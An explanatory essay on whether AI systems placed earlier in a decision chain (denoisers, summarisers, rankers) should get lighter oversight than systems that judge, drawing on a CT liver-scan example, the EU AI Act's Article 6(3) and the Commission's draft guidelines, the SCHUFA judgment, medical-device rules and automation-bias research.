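# Should an AI system's place in the decision chain determine how closely it is overseen?

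## What a decision chain is and what oversight consists of

A decision chain is a series of steps leading from raw evidence to an action, in which each step uses the output of the one before. Hospitals, courts, banks and employers run such chains, and AI systems now do some of the steps. Some of these systems change what a decision-maker sees, for example by cleaning up a scan, ordering search results or shortening a file. Others output a conclusion, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. Many rules require more testing and more human checking of a system that outputs a conclusion than of one that prepares the evidence. Here, a position rule is any rule that bases the intensity of oversight on how close a system is to the final decision.

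### A CT scan for liver metastases

For example, a patient who has had bowel cancer comes back for a CT scan because the cancer may have spread to the liver. The scanner takes X-ray measurements. Software turns them into an image and removes much of the noise, the random grain that gets worse as the radiation dose falls. A detection program marks spots that could be metastases, tumours that have spread from elsewhere. A radiologist reads the marked image and writes a report, and a team of surgeons and oncologists uses the report to choose a treatment.

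Upstream means nearer to the raw evidence, and downstream means nearer to the final decision, so the denoising software is upstream of the detector, which is upstream of the radiologist. The denoiser is a transforming system, meaning AI that changes, selects, orders or condenses evidence without stating a conclusion about the case. The detector is a judging system, meaning AI that does state a conclusion, such as "there is probably a lesion here", a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation.

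Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, ran the scanning, denoising and reading steps on 44 people with known liver metastases. Each person had one scan at the standard dose and two at lower doses, which averaged 54% and 36% of the standard. The team reconstructed every scan with both an older iterative method and a deep-learning denoiser. Two radiologists then searched the images without knowing the dose or the method. In one patient, both radiologists found a 9 mm metastasis in the standard-dose image from the older method but missed it in the denoised images from the two lower-dose scans.

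Those weaker scans looked smoother than the standard-dose scans. Across all patients, measured noise in the liver averaged 8.1 and 8.8 units in the denoised images at the two lower doses, compared with 11.2 units in the standard-dose images from the older method. A radiologist who missed the metastasis was therefore probably looking at a smoother image than the one that showed it. This is a silent error, meaning one that a reader cannot notice from the output alone.

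The denoiser probably did not erase the lesion. Radiologists found fewer lesions at the lower dose, but at equal dose the number they found did not differ significantly between the two reconstruction methods. The denoiser did remove the grain, which rose to 13.5 and 15.4 units under the older method and gave at least a hint that the scan contained less information.

Systems that make judgments can also make errors that leave no visible sign. When a detector misses a lesion, no mark appears on the screen for the radiologist to question. The radiologist can still search the image for missed lesions, but checking for a denoising system's errors can be harder because the hospital may not keep the original image readily available.

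### Stage and level

The usual vocabulary for a machine's place in such a chain comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sorted the functions that automation can take over into four stages:

1. information acquisition
2. information analysis
3. decision and action selection
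4. action implementation

In the CT chain, the scanner and the denoiser belong to acquisition, the team's choice of treatment is decision selection, and the surgery or chemotherapy is implementation.

The detector is harder to place in the chain. Its mark on the liver is analysis for the treatment team, but for the radiologist, who must decide whether the liver contains lesions, it is already a proposed answer. A system's position therefore depends on which decision we treat as the end of the chain, and several decisions in a hospital could count as the end.

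Parasuraman and colleagues stress that one system can have different levels of automation in different stages. Researchers often score each stage from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic). *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, a tool for executive coaching that records a client's nonverbal behaviour and picks out unusual moments without the coach's help, which is level 10 for acquisition and analysis. The coach works out what a moment means and what to do about it, which is level 1 for the other two stages. A cockpit alarm that calls out "pull up!" scores 4 on decision selection because it suggests a single course of action and leaves the flying to the pilot.

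A system's stage in the chain and its level of automation are separate, and a position rule tracks only the stage. In the CT chain, the denoiser acts early but runs at close to the top level of automation, since nobody approves its changes pixel by pixel. The detector acts later but at a lower level if the radiologist accepts or dismisses each mark. Judged by stage, the detector would then count as the more automated of the two, even though the denoiser has the higher level of automation.

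The four stages are more useful for description than for prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, report that human-factors models have shown little use in predicting how well people and machines perform together. A system's stage and level identify where it acts, but estimating how much harm it can do there requires separate evidence.

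### Where transforming shades into judging

Researchers who catalogue medical AI draw a similar distinction, between devices that use AI to analyse data and devices that use it to generate data. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorisations by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found over 100 devices that generate data. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026), which applies their scheme to intensive care, defines analysis as interpreting or evaluating existing data. Carey, in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, reports that the 1,016 authorisations cover 736 distinct devices, of which 85.6% analyse data and the rest generate it, a category that includes image enhancement.

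Generation and analysis correspond only roughly to transforming and judging. About 65% of the analysis devices measure or locate things, for instance by outlining an organ and computing its volume. A liver volume is new information about the patient, but it is not a diagnosis, and whether it is a conclusion about the case depends on what the surgeon wanted to know.

Search engines blur the line further. A ranking looks like a mere arrangement of documents, yet something has to determine the order. In the classical theory, which *Towards a Relevance Posterior in Neural Information Access* (2026) sets out, a system sorts documents by their probability of relevance. For a query $q$ and a document $d$,

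$$p(d \mid q) = \frac{p(q \mid d)\,p(d)}{p(q)}.$$

The term $p(q)$ is the same for every document, so it has no effect on the order. The prior $p(d)$ is the weight a document carries before anyone has typed a query. The likelihood $p(q \mid d)$ measures how well the document accounts for the words of the query, and a simple version multiplies one factor for each word $t$:

$$p(q \mid d) = \prod_{t \in q} \big(\lambda P(t \mid d) + (1-\lambda) P(t \mid C)\big).$$

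Here $P(t \mid d)$ is the word's frequency in the document and $P(t \mid C)$ is its frequency in the whole collection. Without the collection term, a document that lacked one query word would score zero, however good the rest of it was. The value of $\lambda$ determines how much a missing word lowers the score. Someone has to choose $\lambda$ and the prior, and both choices are judgments about which documents should rank first.

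In newer rankers, the relevance judgment is more explicit. For example, monoT5 is a language model trained to answer "true" or "false" when asked whether a document is relevant. The probability of "true" is the document's score. Sorting by that score gives a ranking, and applying a threshold to it gives a set of verdicts. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight rankers, including monoT5, as judges, either by reading off the true-or-false answer or by applying a threshold to the score. With the true-or-false method, the rankers matched or beat UMBRELA, a purpose-built relevance judge, in roughly 40% of comparisons on agreement with human assessors and in about half of the comparisons on how well they ordered competing search systems. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, likewise treat ranking and judging as fundamentally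 similar tasks, since both estimate how relevant a document is to a query.

A document ranker still counts as a transforming system on the definition above, because relevance seems to be a property of the document. Ranking a treatment guideline first in search results implies nothing about the patient. But when the ranked items are themselves the options, the top item is a recommendation. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* discusses iDAScore, software that ranks embryos for transfer to the womb, and the embryo it ranks first is a recommendation. Radiology triage software is mixed in another way, since it outputs a yes-or-no prediction about a scan, which is used to move the scan up the radiologist's queue.

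Summarising a text involves judging what is important in it. In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) defined a summary as a "reductive transformation" of a text, by selection or generalisation, based on "what is important in the source". Sparck Jones described two ways to make this judgment. In text extraction, a program selects sentences that score well on general signs of importance, such as word statistics, position and cue phrases. In fact extraction, a designer decides beforehand which kinds of fact matter, and the program looks only for those and ignores the rest, including points the original author may have thought central.

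Sparck Jones also held that a general-purpose summary is an illusion, because what a summary should contain depends on what its readers want it for. Suppose the treatment team in the CT example gets a one-page summary of the patient's file. The surgeon needs to know about a blood thinner, and the oncologist about a bad reaction to an earlier drug. A summary that looks complete but leaves out the blood thinner removes a reason against operating, even though it states no conclusion about surgery.

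Even the denoiser fits this pattern. Its makers train it on high-dose and low-dose data, and it learns what amounts to a standard for which variation in an image is grain and which is anatomy. Every transforming system probably contains some judgment. Such systems differ from others because their judgment never appears as a statement that a reader could dispute.

### The parts of oversight

Oversight intensity is how much a system is tested, documented, reviewed by humans and monitored, and how far people have a right to challenge its output. Any one of these can increase or decrease without the others changing.

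Testing before release ranges from bench measurements to randomised trials. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) states the usual principle for medical software, that evidence should be proportionate to the risks of the software's function and context, but practice is looser. Of 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024, 24% had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials. Devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* sets out a demanding standard that includes randomised comparisons, independent replication, regulatory review and settled legal responsibility, and says that AI embryo selection has not yet met all of it.

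Documentation records what a system is for, which version is running and who approved it. Monitoring continues after release and looks for failures that testing missed. Both apply when a developer updates a model. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (2026) argues that version changes "cannot be silent" and should require regression testing (repeating earlier tests to check that the update broke nothing) and a traceable approval. The article also bases oversight partly on a system's position in the decision chain. Under its rule, an AI agent that retrieves passages and drafts text for a clinician to sign counts as assistive documentation. Once the agent writes discrete data into the patient's record or proposes executable orders, it looks like a medical device and carries heavier duties.

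Human review means that a person checks individual outputs before anyone acts on them, and its value depends on what that person can see. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* gives the example of a tool that labels a skin lesion benign or malignant. The clinician can check the label against the original photograph before deciding. To review a denoised scan or a summary in the same way, a reviewer would have to open the raw scan or the full file, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

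The last part of oversight is owed to the person the decision affects, who should be told that an AI system took part and given a way to challenge the result. European data protection law gives people a right of this kind over automated decisions, so this right also depends on what counts as the decision.

To state the question more exactly, let $s$ be the stakes, meaning the harm that follows if the final decision is wrong, and let $k$ be the number of steps between a system and that decision. Write $O(s,k)$ for oversight intensity. Under a position rule, $O$ falls as $k$ grows while $s$ stays the same. We hold $s$ fixed because many upstream tools do low-stakes work, which is reason enough to oversee them less. A spell-checker, for example, gets less scrutiny than a cancer detector because its errors do less harm. The denoiser and the detector in the CT chain make a fairer comparison because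 they serve the same patient, and an error in either could lead to the same untreated metastasis.

Counting $k$ can be difficult when AI is built into other equipment. A denoiser sold separately is plainly a step in the chain, but the same denoiser inside a scanner can be mistaken for part of the imaging hardware. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds that a substantial share of FDA authorisations for AI now concerns functions built into imaging equipment, but it does not establish how manufacturers label them.

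The answer may also differ between parts of oversight. A denoiser's distance from the final decision might justify not having a person review every image it processes, but not skipping a trial of the denoiser itself. The right to challenge is the hardest part to apply to systems early in the chain, because a patient who can dispute a diagnosis can't dispute a noise filter without knowing it was used.

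## How current law uses a system's position

Article 6(3) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act exempts some systems from the Act's high-risk tier if they do only early or minor work within a high-risk use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Without the exemption, anyone who sells a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it.

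### Article 6(3) and material influence

The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, in particular because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system qualifies if it does at least one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates.
2. It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by polishing a finished text.
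3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The Act's example is a check for anomalies in a teacher's past grading.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or linking files.

The exemption does not cover profiling, so a system that uses personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, health or performance at work stays high-risk however small its task.

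The company that sells the system makes this classification itself. It has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can later overrule it and impose fines. If the classification stands, neither the seller nor the organisation that uses the system has to meet the high-risk duties. Article 86 lets people ask what part a high-risk Annex III system played in a decision that significantly affects them, but this right doesn't cover exempt systems.

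Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a system without material influence as one that has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". This could be read counterfactually, so that a system has influence if a different output would have led to a different decision. It could also be read evaluatively, so that a system has influence only if its output assesses the case, for example with a score or a recommendation. For example, speech-to-text software in a benefits office might turn "fifteen hours a week" into "fifty hours a week", and the applicant might lose the benefit as a result. On the evaluative reading, the software would still have no influence, because the transcript doesn't assess the case.

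### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply Article 6 of the AI Act and work through examples for each listed use. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies and national authorities will probably still use the guidelines as a starting point.

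Under paragraph 107, whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the decision-making process and its "proximity to the final human decision". A task that meets this test may qualify as preparatory in any field, so distance from the final decision can reduce oversight even when the stakes are as high as in an asylum claim. Paragraph 108 is easier to apply. It lets a preparatory system supply a general input, such as references to the relevant legal provisions, but not a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case.

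Under paragraph 93, ranking is more than a narrow procedural task because a system that scores or ranks input data, or labels it "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessment, makes a value judgement about it. In the European Commission's example, software in a visa office may scan each file, convert it to text, sort the pages into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents in a way that evaluates them, hides any of them or suggests next steps.

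A company could still try to avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. Paragraph 75 is meant to stop this. Where several AI systems jointly influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as one system, and the parts lose any exemption they would have had alone. In one example, software for courts that handle many near-identical cases has one module that extracts the facts of each claim and groups similar claims, another that finds earlier decisions, and a third that proposes text for the judgment. The fact-extracting module could be exempt as a separate product, but it is high-risk as part of the package.

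Another example pairs an AI system with a simple rules engine that is not AI. The AI system outputs only general statistics, such as how often travellers on a given route overstay their visas. The rules engine applies those rates to named travellers and flags some of them for extra checks. The combination is high-risk, even though neither part is high-risk alone.

Paragraph 76 keeps the exemption for preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" an individual case. Read literally, the second condition would exclude most transforming systems, because they exist to feed later steps. Suppose a border agency buys a video denoiser from one company and a face-recognition program from another. If the denoised video feeds a match that an officer acts on, the denoiser should probably lose its exemption. If the video goes straight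 to an officer's screen, the denoiser seems to keep its exemption, because it feeds no later AI output. The guidelines therefore require tracing a system's effects further down the chain when the next step is a machine than when it is a person.

### The examples side by side

The European Commission sorts its examples into three groups. Some systems are high-risk. Others fall within a listed use but are exempt, though the company must still document and register them. The rest fall outside the list, so the company doesn't have to do either. The point numbers below refer to Annex III.

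| System | Treatment in the draft | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral summaries of asylum interviews, 7(c) | Exempt | Preparatory, if they give no advice and do not assess credibility |
| Denoising of border video, 7(d) | Exempt | Preparatory, if the system detects nobody and prompts no response |
| Denoising of recorded migration interviews, 7(a) | Exempt | Preparatory, if the system implies nothing about deception |
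| Enhancement of forensic images, 6(c) | Outside the list | Does not evaluate the reliability of evidence |
| Transcription of court hearings, 8(a) | Outside the list | Technical recording without analysis |
| Chronologies built from case evidence, 8(a) | Outside the list | Organises facts without drawing conclusions |
| Selection of key arguments from court transcripts, 8(a) | May be high-risk | Goes beyond transcription |
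| Summaries of medical reports for benefit decisions, 5(a) | Exempt | The case handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Flagging of benefit claims for fraud checks, 5(a) | High-risk | A flag determines who faces scrutiny or delay |
| Transcription of emergency calls with keyword spotting, 5(d) | Outside the list | Does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Filing of CVs in a searchable database, 4(a) | Exempt | Limited function without material impact |
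| Ranking of CVs, 4(a) | High-risk | Rankings are a main input to the shortlist |

Most of these lines are consistent on the evaluative reading. The exempt and excluded systems clean, copy, file or condense material, while the high-risk ones score, rank, flag or recommend. The Commission applies the same distinction to very similar tools. Software that highlights verbatim differences between an asylum seeker's current and earlier statements is exempt, but software that identifies the differences relevant to credibility is high-risk.

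A system's distance from the decision explains less about whether it is high-risk. Fraud-flagging software is high-risk even though it is used well before a benefits office decides anything, since a case handler first investigates each flagged claim. Targeted job advertising comes even earlier, before anyone has applied, but the European Commission counts it as high-risk because it affects who learns about a vacancy. So proximity to the decision, which is half of the test in paragraph 107, seems to have little effect of its own. In most examples, the classification depends on whether the output evaluates a person or a piece of evidence, and such outputs tend to come late in the chain.

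The reasoning about job advertising is that someone who never sees the advertisement cannot get the job. The same reasoning, applied to transcription, would give a different answer from the Commission's. The court software in the draft separates speakers, adds punctuation and corrects legal terms, and its transcript goes into the case file. The Commission concedes that inaccuracies "may affect fundamental rights" but leaves the system outside point 8(a) because its intended purpose is technical recording.

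This reading is fair, since the Act classifies systems by intended purpose, but it leaves possible harm out of the classification. If the software attributes a defendant's words to a witness, the judge reads a transcript that shows no sign of the mistake. The court may still have the audio, but someone has to suspect the error before checking it.

The draft also exempts a chatbot that answers benefits officers' factual questions, such as how old an applicant is. The European Commission acknowledges that the officer's decision on eligibility "depends on the answers given by the chatbot", but exempts it because the answers are existing facts and the officer must review them. Yet a wrong age can decide a claim, so the chatbot's influence is material on the counterfactual reading. Similarly, if the CV filing system fails to extract a candidate's degree, that candidate may never appear in a recruiter's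 search.

Several other distinctions are hard to defend even on the evaluative reading. The visa software must not hide documents, and a similar filing tool for asylum cases must not omit any items. But every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to omit takes the judgment of importance that Sparck Jones described. The Commission's conditions for asylum summaries mostly restrict additions. The software may not add elements that the applicant did not state, assess credibility, connect the statements to the law or suggest an outcome. None of these conditions clearly covers a summary that omits a threat the applicant mentioned only once.

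The conditions on human checking also differ. In the benefits examples, a summary of an interview is exempt to the extent that the case handler was present and can check it. The asylum example has no such condition, although a wrong refusal can send a person back to persecution. Britain is outside the Act's territory, but its Home Office has already piloted summaries of this kind. The European Commission cites automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, as a reason to treat border lie detectors as high-risk even when an officer makes the final decision. It does not discuss the same tendency in officers who read a summary.

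The Commission's treatment of search conflicts more directly with paragraph 93. It exempts a public case-law database that accepts natural-language queries and summarises the results, because it considers this a narrow procedural task. But natural-language search usually sorts results by estimated relevance, and so ranks input data.

The draft tries to distinguish search engines, which match keywords or an area of law, from high-risk legal assistants, which select precedents by analysing the facts of the case. But a judge can type those facts into a search engine, which then does much the same work as the assistant. The search engine's classification still depends on the purpose the company gave it.

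Some differences come from the wording of Annex III and have little to do with the technology. An image enhancement tool used at the border is on the list but exempt, and the company that sells it must register it. A similar tool used in a police investigation is not on the list, because the relevant policing entry covers only systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, so the company that sells it does not have to register it. The Commission describes the restored forensic material as something experts can examine and rely upon.

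Emergency call tools show how small the difference between high-risk systems and others can be. The transcription tool outside the high-risk list picks out keywords from callers who are panicked or hard to hear. A high-risk assistant also transcribes calls and listens for keywords, but it compares them with past calls and helps the call-taker judge how severe the emergency is. The two tools do have different functions, but a misheard word could delay an ambulance in either case.

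### Regulated products and the new dates

The Article 6(3) exemption applies only to the uses in Annex III. AI in regulated products comes under Article 6(1), which makes a system high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product needs outside assessment before sale. Many medical devices meet both conditions, since EU device law generally requires outside assessment of software that supplies information for diagnosis. The denoiser in the liver-scan example would therefore probably be high-risk, with no exemption for preparatory work, while a denoiser for border video is exempt even though it may use similar methods.

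Article 6(1) also contains a test based on the consequences of failure. An AI component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety purpose, but the software is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would cause discomfort or a higher bill.

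An assessor applies this test by examining the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. The company's stated purpose matters less than it does under Annex III. For court transcription, an assessor would similarly ask what happens when the transcript is wrong, a question the Commission has already partly answered.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

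The guidelines may change before then. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the European Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The Commission can also change the exemption itself, by adding conditions to Article 6(3) or modifying the existing ones.

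### SCHUFA and the credit score

The Court of Justice has rejected an argument based on a system's position in the decision chain in data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person must generally have safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

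The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-information agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which would put its score upstream of the decision and outside the rule on decisions.

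The Court disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every loan applicant with a low score.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory act, the woman could not use the rules on automated decisions to demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The lender would have to explain the score instead, but it had not made the calculation and generally could not see it.

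The Court therefore considers how much the next person in the chain relies on an output. A company cannot settle this by calling its product preparatory, because reliance depends on what lenders do with the score. This brings the Court closer to the counterfactual reading of influence, but strong reliance is not quite the same thing, since a lender may rely heavily on a score and still reach the decision it would have reached without it.

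It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to transforming systems. A credit score is a prediction about a person, which the GDPR treats as profiling, and it can come close to deciding the case by itself. A neutral summary of an asylum interview doesn't predict anything about the applicant or come close to deciding the case. An official who decides from the summary alone relies on it as strongly as any lender relies on a score, but a court would still have to find that the summary, or the processing behind it, amounted to a decision, which the judgment does not establish. The judgment does show that EU law can attach duties to an early step because of how people use it later, which is harder to do under a classification based on intended purpose.

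### Medical software

Medical device regulators combine position with stakes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework in 2014 that sorts medical software into four risk categories. One axis is the state of the patient's condition: critical, serious or non-serious. The other is the significance of the software's information to the clinical decision:

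- Informing software gathers relevant information or lists options.
- Driving software guides the next step, for instance by aiding a diagnosis or picking out early signs of disease.
- Treating or diagnosing software provides the information on which someone acts immediately or soon.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
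| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV carries the highest risk. The table follows a simple formula. Score the stakes $s$ as 3 for critical, 2 for serious and 1 for non-serious, and score distance from the decision $k$ as 1 for treating or diagnosing, 2 for driving and 3 for informing. The category is then

$$C(s,k) = \max(1,\; s + 2 - k).$$

The category drops by one for each step away from the decision and for each step down in severity, until it reaches the minimum. Software that informs a decision about a critical illness therefore gets the same category as software that diagnoses a minor one. This rule explicitly weighs position against stakes, whereas under Article 6(3) performing a preparatory task can exempt a system from nearly all the high-risk duties at once, whatever the field.

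The three levels fit transforming systems poorly. If metastatic cancer counts as critical, a liver-lesion detector that aids diagnosis would be in category III. A denoiser produces an image but no clinical statement, so it might seem only to inform the decision and belong in category II. But the radiologist may rely on that image for everything they report about the liver. The framework does not cover a denoiser built into the scanner, because the IMDRF wrote the categories for software that is not part of a hardware device.

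US law comes closer to reversing the order. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, which takes it out of device regulation by the FDA. Software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
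2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Suppose a program reads the liver patient's written record, recommends a chemotherapy regimen, and shows the oncologist the guideline and facts it used. That program may fall outside device law, even though it acts immediately before the treatment decision. The denoiser fails the first condition because it processes a medical image, no matter how early it acts. It needs FDA review, usually to show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The lesion detector fails the same condition, so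 this rule treats the two systems alike, although one transforms the CT image and the other judges it.

In January 2026, the FDA further relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software that makes recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally still counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that processes images is still regulated as a device.

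There is a reasonable case for this order. An oncologist can compare a recommended drug with the guideline that supports it, but a radiologist can't check a denoised image by reading an explanation of the denoiser. The statute's first condition depends on the type of data, however, so the statute does not apply that reasoning to all early steps. A program that summarizes the patient's written record processes no image, so the first condition does not subject it to device regulation. It may be exempt if the clinician can review the basis of its output, which here is the full record.

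## The case for lighter oversight of early steps

In the CT chain, the radiologist, the surgeon and the oncologist all act after the denoiser, and any of them may notice that something is wrong. Suppose a system makes a harmful error in a fraction $e$ of cases, and each of the $k$ steps between the system and the decision independently catches a fraction $c$ of the errors that reach it. With stakes $s$, the expected harm per case is

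$$H = e\,(1-c)^k\,s.$$

If each check catches half of the errors that reach it ($c = 1/2$), half survive one check but only an eighth survive three. This is probably the best reason for a position rule, since later checks catch some of the errors that oversight would otherwise have to catch. But the argument depends heavily on $c$. For a silent error, $c$ is close to zero unless someone has other evidence, such as an MRI scan of the same liver. Without such evidence, distance from the decision gives little protection.

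Automation bias is a reason to expect $c$ to be especially low just after a recommendation. A radiologist who sees an unannotated image has to decide what it contains, but one who sees the words "probable metastasis" can simply agree. The bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, traces the bias to users, technical design and organisations. A systematic review of 74 studies lists giving people information instead of a recommendation as a design choice that tends to reduce the bias.

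Early systems can also be harder to test for every use. A lesion detector has one job, and a hospital can compare its marks with biopsy results. But a CT denoiser may process scans of 20 body regions at five doses, for ten diseases in each region, and testing every combination separately would take 1,000 studies. FDA researchers acknowledge this burden for denoising software. Testing the later judgment seems more practical because its purpose is known. Under a rule based on stage, companies also know in advance which duties apply.

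Human-factors slides from the US National Academies similarly advise designers to automate diagnosis and situation assessment rather than decision making. They warn that this reduces the benefits of automation as well as the harm from its failures. In the flight experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this division of work than under full automation.

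This advice concerns which tasks to give a machine. It doesn't imply that a machine that handles early steps needs less testing, because a pilot deciding whether to fire on a target depends on the computer having identified it correctly.

### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The main quantitative support comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments in fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it worked at a higher level within a stage, at a later stage, or at more stages.

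Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and gave tied ranks to results that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. With the usual correction for ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{n_x\,n_y}}.$$

$C$ counts the pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scored higher, and $D$ counts the pairs in which it scored lower. Of all the pairs, $n_x$ differ in automation and $n_y$ differ in result. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do better with the highest than with the other two, which tie. Then $C=2$, $D=0$, $n_x=3$ and $n_y=2$, so $\tau = 2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.816$. Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how much harm it does, because a small advantage gives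 the same value as a huge one if both are statistically significant.

Onnasch and colleagues averaged the values across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.509 |
| Main task, after automation broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.242 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.291 |

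With more automation, people performed better while the machine worked and worse after it broke down. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Results varied a good deal between experiments. Of the nine that measured performance after a breakdown, five showed a decline and three showed no clear effect. Situation awareness, which means knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing, fell in five of 11 experiments and rose in two.

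Six experiments bear most directly on position because they compared automation of information analysis with automation of action selection. Automating action selection tended to improve routine performance (average tau 0.68) but worsen performance after a breakdown (average tau −0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, and recommend keeping operators involved in choosing actions when recovery from failure matters.

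The figure of −0.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. Those two gave values of −0.816 and −1. Onnasch and Manzey, two of the meta-analysis's four authors, were on both research teams. The two results agree, but they are limited evidence for a general boundary between safer and riskier automation.

### Breakdowns and silent errors

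The failure measure covered complete breakdowns, after which operators had to do the automated task by hand. In the CT chain, the equivalent would be the denoiser crashing and leaving the radiologist with a grainy image. The radiologist would know at once that the software had failed. But if the denoiser blurred away a metastasis, it would keep running, and nobody would take over from it.

The meta-analysis included silent errors only indirectly. Some experiments recorded how often people followed wrong advice or overlooked a problem that the automation had also missed. Onnasch and colleagues counted such mistakes as signs of poor situation awareness, so these mistakes contributed to the −0.294 figure but not the −0.337 figure.

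None of the 18 experiments compared heavy automation of an early stage with light automation of a late one. Onnasch and colleagues say their ranking could not cover such a comparison because there is no common scale for stages and levels. But a regulator has to make this comparison between the highly automated denoiser and the less automated detector. Late-stage automation is also usually added to early-stage automation, so part of its apparent harm may come from having more automation overall.

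Onnasch and colleagues count forming a diagnosis from symptoms as information analysis, so the boundary differs from the line between transforming and judging. The lesion detector is on the same side of the boundary as the denoiser, and a program that recommends chemotherapy is on the other. Assessing an asylum seeker's credibility is also analysis in this scheme, although the European Commission's draft treats it very differently from writing a neutral summary. The meta-analysis gives some reason to oversee a treatment recommendation more closely than a diagnosis, but little reason to oversee a diagnosis more closely than a denoised scan.

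### Aids that were wrong without warning

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested what happens when an aid keeps working but gives wrong information. They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but when the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots who had no aid.

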